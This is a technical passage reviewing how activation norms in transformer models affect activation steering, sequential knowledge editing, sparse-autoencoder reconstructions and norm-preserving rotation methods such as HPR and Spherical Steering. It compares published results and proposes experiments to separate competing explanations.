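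Scaling by each token's own norm has another advantage in a pre-norm model, where the next sublayer receives only the activation's direction. The rule can be written as h′ = ‖h‖(ĥ + rv), where ĥ is the direction of h, so the new direction depends on ĥ, r and v but not on ‖h‖. If the edit is scaled by the layer's average norm instead, two tokens with the same direction but different norms can have different directions afterwards.

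### Does a relative strength mean the same thing at every depth?

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* says that r has the same meaning at every layer. This is true of how far the edit turns the activation at the layer where it is applied, but an earlier edit has more layers over which its relative size can shrink. Suppose norms grow by 17% per layer and later layers neither amplify nor remove the added vector. With r = 0.5, a vector added five layers before the end has 23% of the length of the final unsteered activation, and one added twenty layers before the end has 2%.

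Early steering is not necessarily ten times weaker, because more sublayers read an early edit and can respond by writing more of the same concept. That response may not fully offset the weakening, so researchers still have to tune r for each layer. The appropriate strength also varies between models. Vitenko chose a separate strength for each of the larger Qwen3 models, and Heidari and colleagues found that a nominal strength of 0.8 produced some empty answers in Qwen3-32B, while a strength of 1 produced none in three other models.

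The fading may help explain why strong steering does more damage in late layers, where an edit has few layers left to dilute it. Srivastav examined 20 combinations of model and language direction across the full depth of the network. Strong steering eventually caused repetitive or otherwise broken text in all of them, typically from about 75% depth onward. But the edits may also have been larger in late layers. Srivastav multiplied each strength by the distance between the two languages' activations at that layer, and in Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, the strongest settings gave especially large values of ρ in the later layers. Comparing failure rates across layers at equal ρ would separate the two explanations.

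### What happens as the strength rises?

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) studies this question in a simplified model without layers or normalisation. The model represents each context by a vector h and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the token scores. Steering adds αv to h, where v is the average vector for contexts that express a concept minus the average for contexts that do not.

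If the model has learned its training data perfectly, steering changes the score of each token z at a constant rate M(z). This rate measures how much more likely z is after contexts with the concept than after contexts without it, on a logarithmic scale. If p(z) is the token's original probability, the steered probability is

p(z)e^(αM(z)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the current average, weighted by probability. But steering keeps raising that average, because probability moves to the tokens with the largest M. Most tokens therefore rise at first and then fall. A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows the pattern:

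| α | Token with M = 2 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 2 | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| 3 | 86% | 13% | 1% |

If the first two tokens both belong to the concept, its total probability rises steadily from 40% to 99%, even though one of the tokens peaks early. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve in their model. They also show that for small α the loss increases by

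½ α² × (average variance of M)

Doubling the strength of a weak intervention therefore roughly quadruples the increase in loss. In this model, any change to the predictions raises the loss because they were already perfect.

Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed with the theory. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell, and the loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0. The presence of the concept in the output usually followed an S-shaped curve. The main exceptions were punctuation tokens, which sometimes became more likely than any word related to the concept.

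For very large α the loss reached a plateau because normalisation limits the length of the vectors that later sublayers can write. A long enough steering vector therefore outweighs both the original activation and everything the model adds afterwards. The direction of the final activation approaches that of v, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the prompt. At α = 200, steering toward joy made words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens.

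To reach this plateau, the steering vector must be much longer than the final activation would be without steering. If norms grow by 17% per layer, a vector added eight layers before the end with a relative strength of 2 would still be too short. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not scale v to length 1 in their main experiments, so their values of α are not relative strengths and cannot be used as a threshold for other models. They recommend finding the largest α that does not break the output, then choosing a smaller value that expresses the concept without raising the loss too much.

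### Repeated edits to the weights

Steering leaves the weights alone, but knowledge editing changes them to replace individual facts. Two common methods, ROME and MEMIT, first find an output vector for a feed-forward network that would make the model state the new fact. They then adjust the network's second matrix so that it produces this vector when the model reads the subject of the fact. MEMIT chooses the new matrix Ŵ to minimise

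λ Σ‖Ŵk − W₀k‖² + Σ‖Ŵkₑ − vₑ‖²

W₀ is the old matrix. The first sum, weighted by λ, covers inputs k whose outputs should stay the same. The second covers the edited facts, with inputs kₑ and desired outputs vₑ. The formula does not directly limit the size of Ŵ.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four methods. The Frobenius norm of the edited matrices grew every time, but the norm of the residual stream fell. With ROME, which edits layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, activation norms were unchanged before that layer and lower after it. By layer 40, the average norm was little more than half its original value.

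In the unedited model, norms grow by about 4.5% per layer in this range. If the edit left the norm at layer 17 unchanged and halved the norm at layer 40, growth slowed to about 1.4% per layer. This is consistent with the formula for the norm of a sum. An edited network can turn the stream in an unusual direction, and later layers may then write vectors that are shorter or no longer point along the stream. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

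They tested whether activations still resembled those of their own layer after editing. For each pair of layers in the unedited model, they trained a linear classifier to tell which of the two an activation came from. The classifiers were almost 100% accurate. After 2,000 edits, the classifiers often assigned activations from layers beyond the edited one to the wrong layer.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the activations had changed direction as well as norm. But the classifiers received the raw activations, so the change in norm could have caused some of the errors. At 4.5% growth per layer, an activation with half its usual norm has the same norm as one from about 16 layers earlier. Scaling all activations to norm 1 before training the classifiers would show how many of the errors come from direction.

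The follow-up paper *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and to 10,000 edits. In Llama 3 8B, the norms of the edited matrices grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with a newer method, AlphaEdit. The edited layers also wrote longer vectors on average. The team calls this "importance hacking", because the edits succeed partly by making the edited layers' output outweigh what other layers contribute. The imbalance is greater when the residual stream has a smaller norm. If an edited layer writes vectors twice as long into a stream with half the norm, their size relative to the stream quadruples.

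The norms of the weight matrices in Llama 2 7B also grew during ordinary fine-tuning and further pretraining, but this did not hurt performance. The earlier study suggests this is because all the matrices grew together. That explanation fits a pre-norm model, in which multiplying the embedding and every write by the same number would leave all directions unchanged.

As a remedy, the follow-up constrains the Frobenius norm of the edited matrix, and the resulting problem can still be solved directly, without gradient descent. It also stops the search for each output vector as soon as the new fact becomes the most likely answer. Together, these changes allowed 10,000 edits without a loss of performance on other tasks. The constraint is probably not the only reason for the improvement, since stopping early by itself delayed the decline with MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

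### Replacing an activation with a reconstruction

Researchers sometimes replace an activation with an approximation to test what the approximation captures. For example, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The rebuilt activation can have a smaller norm than the original.

When training penalises the total strength of the directions a sparse autoencoder uses, the autoencoder reconstructs them with less than their true strength. Suppose a direction has true strength a, and training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the reconstructed strength. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so with a = 10 and λ = 2, the autoencoder would use a strength of 9.

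The second reason is that the approximation leaves things out. If the error e is perpendicular to the reconstruction, then

‖reconstruction‖² = ‖h‖² − ‖e‖²

An error 30% as long as the activation makes the reconstruction 4.6% shorter, so every later write is about 5% larger relative to it. The error also rotates the activation by about 17°, which is likely to matter more. Rescaling the reconstruction to the activation's norm would correct its length but not its direction.

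A score for reconstruction quality may not reflect errors in the norm. Vitenko used a pair of models that translate activations into text and back, and scaled the originals and the reconstructions to length 1 before comparing them. A reconstruction with the right direction and half the right norm would therefore have received a perfect score. On this measure, the reconstructions explained 63% of the variance for web and chat text, but only 30% for reasoning.

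The method does not need reconstructions with accurate norms, because it never inserts one into the residual stream. It edits the text description of an activation, reconstructs an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and keeps only the direction of the difference. It then adds a vector in that direction, with its length set by the real activation.

### Moving an activation to another prompt or layer

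In the same pair of models, the one that writes descriptions receives an activation from layer 20 in place of a token's embedding. Vitenko first scales every activation to norm 1,000, slightly above the average of about 900, so the model cannot use differences in norm. In the three models Shin measured, embeddings had norms below 1.11. If Qwen3-1.7B is similar, the inserted vector is hundreds of times longer than an ordinary embedding, and the first few layers can barely change its direction. The model can adapt to this during training, but a copy without that training could not.

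Patchscopes, as Singh and colleagues describe it, needs no extra training and has no rescaling step. It takes an activation from one text and puts it in place of a word in another, such as the x in "Sure, I will tell you about x". The model then continues the text, which may show what the activation represents. The lack of rescaling should matter little if the activation stays in the same layer of a Llama or Qwen model and neither token is an outlier, because the norms of the original and inserted activations will usually be within about 15% of each other.

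Moving an activation between layers can create a much larger mismatch. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an activation moved from layer 28 to layer 7 would be about 13 times too long, so the following layers could barely change its direction. An activation moved from layer 7 to layer 28 would be about 13 times too short, and a single write could overwhelm it. Multiplying the activation by the destination layer's median norm divided by the source layer's median norm corrects the mismatch.

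Correcting the norm does not make the direction typical of the new layer. Vitenko faced a similar problem when moving a steering direction from Qwen3-1.7B to larger models, whose activations have more entries. Vitenko fitted a map between the smaller model's activations and each larger model's, applied it to the direction, rescaled the result to length 1 and tuned the strength for the new model. The transferred direction shortened the larger models' reasoning by 30–35% on 400 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark than GSM8K.

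## Should an edit keep the norm unchanged?

An edit does not need to keep the norm exactly constant. Holding the norm fixed makes little difference when the edit turns an activation only slightly, and it damages the model's fluency more than letting the norm grow when the edit turns the activation a long way. Several norm-preserving methods have beaten additive steering, but they also adjust the edit to each token, which probably matters more than keeping the norm constant.

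### The argument for a constant norm

Pham and Nguyen describe a dilemma for additive steering. A steering vector short enough to keep the norm close to its usual value has little effect on the model's behaviour, but one long enough to change the behaviour gives the activation a norm that its layer rarely produces. In extreme cases, the model then writes gibberish. A rotation avoids the dilemma because it can turn an activation by any angle without changing its norm.

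The probe results described earlier seem to support keeping the norm unchanged. If an activation's direction identifies a concept and its norm does not, an edit can express the concept without changing the norm. But this shows only that changing the norm is unnecessary, not that it does harm.

### How Householder Pseudo-Rotation works

Pham and Nguyen's method, Householder Pseudo-Rotation (HPR), learns from pairs of contrasting answers, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. It processes each activation h in an edited layer in four steps:

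1. A linear probe computes n · h, where n is a learned vector, scaled here to length 1. If the result is negative, the probe labels the activation "false". The probe has no constant term, so the boundary between the two labels is a hyperplane (a flat surface) through zero. HPR leaves activations with the label "true" as they are.
2. HPR reflects a "false" activation across the hyperplane, which gives ḣ = h − 2(n · h)n. A mirror image has the same norm as the original.
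3. A small neural network predicts from h how far the activation should turn. Call this angle φ.
4. HPR rotates h by φ in the plane that contains h and ḣ.

If ψ is the angle between h and ḣ, the result of the last step is

h′ = (sin φ · ḣ + sin(ψ − φ) · h) / sin ψ

The network learns φ from the angle between each activation in a false answer and the activation at the same position in the true answer. For tokens in true answers, it learns to predict zero. Because activations are paired by position, the angle also reflects ordinary differences between the two words at that position.

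For the activation h = (1, 9, 3, 3) from the earlier examples and n = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), n · h is −1, so the probe labels the activation "false". The reflection is (2, 8, 4, 4), which is 11.5° from h. If the network predicts an angle of 30°, the rotation goes past the reflection to about (3.4, 5.7, 5.3, 5.3). All three vectors have norm 10, but their cosines with n are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.41.

The reflection differs from h only by a multiple of n, so the plane of rotation always contains n. HPR therefore turns the activation toward n, as adding a multiple of n would. In the example, adding 5.5n gives the same direction as HPR, with a norm of 10.9 instead of 10. Unlike ordinary additive steering, HPR uses a separate strength for each token and keeps the norm constant.

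### HPR's results on TruthfulQA

Pham and Nguyen compared HPR with ITI, an additive method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). ITI ranks attention heads by how accurately a probe can detect truthfulness in their outputs, then adds a fixed vector to the output of each top-ranked head. The table shows how Llama2-7B-Chat's answers changed on multiple-choice questions with one correct answer.

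| Edit | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.58% | – | – | 29.58% | 70.42% |
| ITI, strength 15 | 33.74% | 6.36% | 2.20% | 27.38% | 64.06% |
| ITI, strength 200 | 23.72% | 14.18% | 20.05% | 9.54% | 56.23% |
| HPR | 51.83% | 28.85% | 6.60% | 22.98% | 41.56% |

ITI at strength 200 and HPR each changed about 35% of the answers. Corrections made up 81% of HPR's changes and 41% of ITI's. At strength 15, which its creators recommend, ITI did less harm but changed fewer than 9% of the answers.

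The methods also affected fluency differently. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Llama 2 had a perplexity of 13.7 both without edits and with HPR. ITI raised it to 14.2 at strength 15 and 133.7 at strength 50. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, ITI at strength 50 raised the perplexity from 12 to more than 4,300, while HPR again left it almost unchanged.

Pham and Nguyen conclude that additive steering cannot change behaviour enough without upsetting the norms, and that HPR succeeds because it preserves them.

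### Did the constant norm cause the improvement?

Comparing HPR with ITI doesn't show whether an edit should keep the norm unchanged, because the two methods differ in much more than the norm. ITI adds the same vector at a given attention head for every token. HPR edits the residual stream, skips the tokens that its probe classifies as true, and uses a separate learned angle for each of the others.

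Pham and Nguyen's tests suggest that the learned angle is essential. When they left it out and only reflected the activations, accuracy was 30.07% in Llama 2, hardly better than with no edit, and slightly worse than with no edit in Llama 3 and Mistral. Reflection preserves the norm as well as the full method does, so a constant norm is not enough. Reflection probably did poorly because it barely moves an activation close to the hyperplane, as in the example.

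The closest control for the norm is a baseline called Diff, in which a neural network predicts a separate vector to add to each activation. It adapts to each token but does not preserve the norm. Its accuracy was 33.74% in Llama 2, the same as ITI's, and in the other two models it did worse than no edit. These poor results may not be due to the change in norm. Diff's network must predict thousands of numbers for each token, whereas HPR's predicts one angle, so Diff's may have learned its task badly. Adding a multiple of n that gives the same direction as HPR would have been a better control.

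The fluency result has another possible explanation. HPR edits activations only at tokens labeled "false", and Pham and Nguyen do not report how many tokens in the Wikipedia articles were. If there were few, perplexity would barely change, whatever the edit did to the norms of those activations.

HPR's advantage also varies a lot. In Mistral it raised accuracy only from 54.28% to 55.01%, well within the standard error of about 2.5 points. In Llama 2, its lead over ITI at strength 15 fell from 18 points in multiple choice to less than one point when the model wrote its own answers. With HPR, 42.3% of those answers resembled the correct reference answers more than the incorrect ones, compared with 41.6% with ITI. HPR edited the five layers with the most accurate probes. Editing more layers lowered accuracy, in Mistral to below the unedited model's, even though all of HPR's edits kept the norm.

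Additive methods differ greatly in how much they damage the model. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compares ITI with ActAdd, which adds a steering vector to the residual stream. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 47% to 59%, and the score on MMLU, the broad exam, rose from 64.7% to 67.2%. ActAdd raised the share of truthful answers to 65% but cut the MMLU score to 46.6%. So an additive method can achieve a substantial part of the effect without any loss of general ability.

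### Angular Steering: rotation in a fixed plane

Angular Steering, the method of Vu and Nguyen, uses one plane for all tokens and layers. To find it, they compute a candidate concept direction at every normalisation step in the model. The first axis of the plane, b₁, is the candidate most similar to the others. The second axis, b₂, is the main direction in which the candidates vary, after subtracting the part along b₁. The part of an activation that lies in the plane is

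P(h) = (h · b₁)b₁ + (h · b₂)b₂

and the method turns this part to a chosen angle θ:

h′ = h − P(h) + ‖P(h)‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The part of the activation outside the plane stays the same and the part inside keeps its length, so the norm is constant. This limits how strongly the method can steer. The concept score is highest at θ = 0, where it equals ‖P(h)‖/‖h‖. If the part in the plane is 30% as long as the whole activation, no angle can produce a score above 0.3. Rotating the whole activation directly toward the concept direction could reach any score.

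This limit may explain some weak results. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested Angular Steering against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found an average improvement of only 2.2 percentage points. The paper attributes this to using the same target angle for every input.

Angular Steering is weak evidence on the norm of the residual stream, because Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalised copy that each sublayer reads, not the stream itself. Preserving the norm has a clear purpose there, since the copy is not normalised again before the sublayer reads it. Doubling the copy's norm would double the size of the sublayer's input.

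When Vu and Nguyen rotated the activations of every token, two models with 3 billion parameters often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that point partly along b₁, kept perplexity much closer to normal. Both versions left the norm unchanged.

### Spherical Steering: rotation toward the concept

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate activations in the residual stream directly toward a concept direction s. They obtain s without training, as the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers. If θ is the angle between h and s, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, then

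h′ = (sin((1 − t)θ) · h + sin(tθ) · ‖h‖s) / sin θ

When t = 0 the activation doesn't change, and when t = 1 it points along s. This formula is called spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp.

A gate chooses t for each token from its concept score c. It first computes δ = −tanh(κc), which is close to 1 for activations that point away from s and close to −1 for those that point toward it. If δ is below a threshold τ, the token stays as it is. Otherwise

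t = m(δ − τ)/(1 − τ)

where m is the largest fraction allowed. The gate can be very sharp. With κ = 20, τ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, a token with a concept score of −0.05 turns by 49°, while one with a score of 0.05 does not turn at all.

The table compares the method with ITI and with CAA, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Accuracy is measured on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option. The generation score is the share of the model's own written answers that are truthful, multiplied by the share that are informative.

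| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Generation score | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: accuracy | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 48.2% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| ITI | 37.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 67.8% |
| CAA | 36.0% | 49.7% | 40.2% | 68.0% |
| Spherical Steering | 50.0% | 54.6% | 48.7% | 77.8% |

Spherical Steering was the best method in every column. You et al. credit the constant norm, but ITI and CAA, unlike Spherical Steering, have no gate and do not adapt to each token. SADI-HEAD does adapt to the input, yet its accuracy was only 38.5% in the Llama model. So adapting is not enough by itself, although SADI-HEAD also differs by editing the attention heads.

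Without the gate, rotation still beat the additive methods on multiple-choice questions in Qwen, but its generation score fell sharply once the strength exceeded 0.6. With the gate, the score stayed stable up to the maximum strength of 1. Both versions preserve the norm, so the stability must come from selecting which tokens to rotate and how far.

Strong rotations can also ruin a model's answers even when the norm stays constant. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, You and colleagues raised m from 0.4 to 1 with a threshold that let most edits through. At m = 1, 97% of the answers were truthful, which a model can achieve by saying almost nothing, but only 12% were informative. Without steering, 38% were truthful and 96% were informative.

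Their most direct comparison of rotation and addition leaves out the gate and measures how much each edit reduces the activations' effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which they vary. When the reduction was the same, accuracy was 8 to 10 points higher with rotation. But the tokens may not have turned by equal angles even when the reduction in rank was equal. You and colleagues also report a threshold of 0.999 for this test, which by their formula would leave nearly every token unedited. If they meant −0.999, t would still depend on each token's concept score, so the rotation would still adapt to the token while the addition did not.

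### Six methods, one direction

To separate the effect of the norm from other differences between methods, Aparin and Gaintseva gave six methods the same concept direction s and applied each one to every token at 75% depth. The table uses descriptive names, with the paper's abbreviations in brackets.

| Method | The edit | Keeps the norm? | Same concept score for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition (CAA) | Add αs, with one α for all tokens | No | No |
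| Rescaled addition (CAA-r) | Add αs, then restore the norm | Yes | No |
| Matched addition (CAA-m) | Add αs, with α chosen for each token to reach a score of γ | No | Yes |
| Matched rotation (S) | Rotate toward s until the score is γ | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed rotation (AS) | Rotate toward s by one angle for all tokens | Yes | No |
| Scaled rotation (SN) | Rotate until the score is γ, then multiply the norm by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

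Matched rotation resembles Spherical Steering, but it has no gate and rotates every token's activation to the same score, whereas Spherical Steering rotates each one a fraction of the way.

Matched addition and matched rotation give each activation the same direction and differ only in the resulting norm. For example, adding 16s to (1, 9, 3, 3) gives (9, 1, 11, 11), with a norm of 18 and a concept score of 0.83. Rotating to the same score gives (5, 0.6, 6.1, 6.1), which is that sum scaled down to norm 10.

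How much the norm grows in matched addition follows from splitting the activation into a part along s and a part perpendicular to it. If c is the starting concept score, the perpendicular part has length ‖h‖√(1 − c²), and adding a multiple of s does not change it. At a final score of γ, this part must make up √(1 − γ²) of the new norm. Therefore

‖h′‖/‖h‖ = √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²)

The next table gives the results for an activation that starts perpendicular to s.

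| Target score γ | Turn | Length of the added vector relative to the norm | Norm after matched addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.005 times the original |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 0.31 | 1.05 times |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.58 | 1.15 times |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 0.98 | 1.40 times |

At low targets the two methods are nearly the same edit, and Aparin and Gaintseva found similar results for both. At high targets, matched addition usually gave much lower perplexity and higher MMLU accuracy. Scores on the steering tasks (truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment) were comparable on average but varied between models and datasets. So the edit that changed the norm did less damage, contrary to the argument for keeping it constant.

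### Raising the norm after a rotation

Scaled rotation tests the effect of the norm even more directly, because the researcher can choose the norm freely. Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the norm by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2 after each rotation. The table compares the original norm with a 20% larger one. It shows perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the last two columns give the change in task score in percentage points.

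| Target score γ | Relative perplexity, original norm | Relative perplexity, norm +20% | Task score, original norm | Task score, norm +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, the larger norm cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. It gave the lowest perplexity of the four settings in all 70 test runs, so the result does not come from a few extreme cases. Task scores changed little, which fits the finding that direction identifies the concept.

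The practical benefit is small, though, because the choice of norm matters most at strengths too high to be useful. A model whose perplexity is 83.5 times its normal value is still unusable. At γ = 0.3, where the model remains reasonably fluent, steering already achieved most of its possible gain on the tasks, and the larger norm made almost no difference.

The best norm for strong edits is also unknown. At γ = 0.7, perplexity was still falling at the largest multiplier tested, 1.2, which is below the multiplier of about 1.4 that corresponds to matched addition. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model was more sensitive to strong edits than the average model, but a larger norm also cut its relative perplexity at γ = 0.5, from 19.2 to 11.2.

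### Why did restoring the norm after plain addition change so little?

Fixed addition and rescaled addition also produce the same direction and differ only in norm, yet they had similar task scores and perplexity at all strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva reported no benefit from restoring the norm. In their paper they treat the difference as too small to matter, but in a separate summary they wrote that restoring the norm makes the generated text worse.

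This is puzzling given the large gap between matched addition and matched rotation, and the paper does not explain it. The first token may be the reason. Its norm is often a hundred or more times larger than those of other tokens, so adding a fixed vector hardly turns it. At a ratio of 100, a vector as long as an ordinary activation would turn it by about 0.6°. The matched methods turn it as far as every other token, by about 44° at γ = 0.7. Because later tokens attend so strongly to the first one, this could do severe damage, which would leave more for a larger norm to reduce.

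The result for fixed rotation fits this explanation. Fixed rotation preserves the norm, as rescaled addition does, but it turns every token's activation by the same angle, including the first token's. At high strengths, the model's perplexity was much higher with fixed rotation than with rescaled addition. Repeating the comparison without editing the first token would show how much of this gap comes from editing that token.

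Some researchers restore the norm as a precaution anyway. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does so by default and reports consistent gains in fluency. But it also keeps the activation's component along the steering vector within a fixed range. That limit can weaken an excessive edit, so it alone could account for the gains.

### Can edits with the same norm and concept score differ?

Fixing both the norm and the concept score still leaves many possible edits. In three dimensions, the vectors of a given length at a given angle to s form a circle, like a line of latitude on a globe. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the corresponding set also has thousands of dimensions. Rotating the activation directly toward s gives the point in this set closest to the original activation.

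Aparin and Gaintseva tested other points in this set by turning the part of the activation perpendicular to s. A turn of 0.1 radians (about 6°) raised perplexity by 5–6%, and a turn of 0.2 radians raised it by 22–23%. Perplexity rose most when they turned this part toward directions in which activations vary a lot. The direct rotation gave the lowest perplexity in almost every test.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that the closest point is nevertheless not always the best. Their method, COAST, gives more weight to changes in directions that the model uses heavily. If h and x are the activation before and after the edit, both scaled to length 1, it minimises

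(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

over all x with the chosen concept score. Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of the original, unscaled activations. If one direction has a weight of 100 in Σ and another a weight of 1, a change of 0.1 costs 1 in the first direction but only 0.01 in the second. When all directions have equal weight, the solution is the direct rotation.

COAST steered more successfully than direct rotation while preserving performance on other tasks. Since both edits have the same norm, COAST's advantage must come from its choice of direction. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the measure of side effects had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on six benchmarks. These results are compatible with those of Aparin and Gaintseva, who tried only a few alternative directions and did not choose them to reduce side effects.

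### Why would a larger norm help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation's norm reflects its capacity, meaning how much information the token can hold. If the norm is fixed, a strong edit fills much of it with one concept and leaves less capacity for the context. A larger norm would restore some of that capacity. They do not test this hypothesis.

If an activation starts perpendicular to s, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shortens the part perpendicular to s to 71% of its original length, while matched addition leaves that part unchanged. But after normalisation, the next sublayer receives the same mixture of concept and context in both cases.

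A simpler explanation is that the larger norm reduces the influence of later writes, although this inference is untested. In the example, those writes have 40% more influence after matched rotation than after matched addition. They are also likely to be worse than usual, because later layers compute them from an activation that the edit has turned by 44°.

This explanation also fits the weak edits. At γ = 0.1 the later writes should be almost normal, so reducing their influence should not help the model. Perplexity was slightly higher with the larger norm, at 1.12 instead of 1.10. If extra norm simply added capacity, it should not have raised perplexity, although a difference this small is weak evidence.

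A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by steering a model at γ = 0.7, with and without the larger norm, and replacing all later writes with those from an unsteered run on the same text. If the larger norm helps by reducing the influence of damaged writes, its benefit should disappear or reverse, because the replacement writes are undamaged. If it helps because the activation can hold more context, some benefit should remain.

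An easier test would be to repeat the original experiment at other depths. Aparin and Gaintseva steered only at 75% depth. If later writes cause the benefit of a larger norm, that benefit should shrink as the edit moves toward the end of the model, and it must be zero after the last layer, where no more writes follow.
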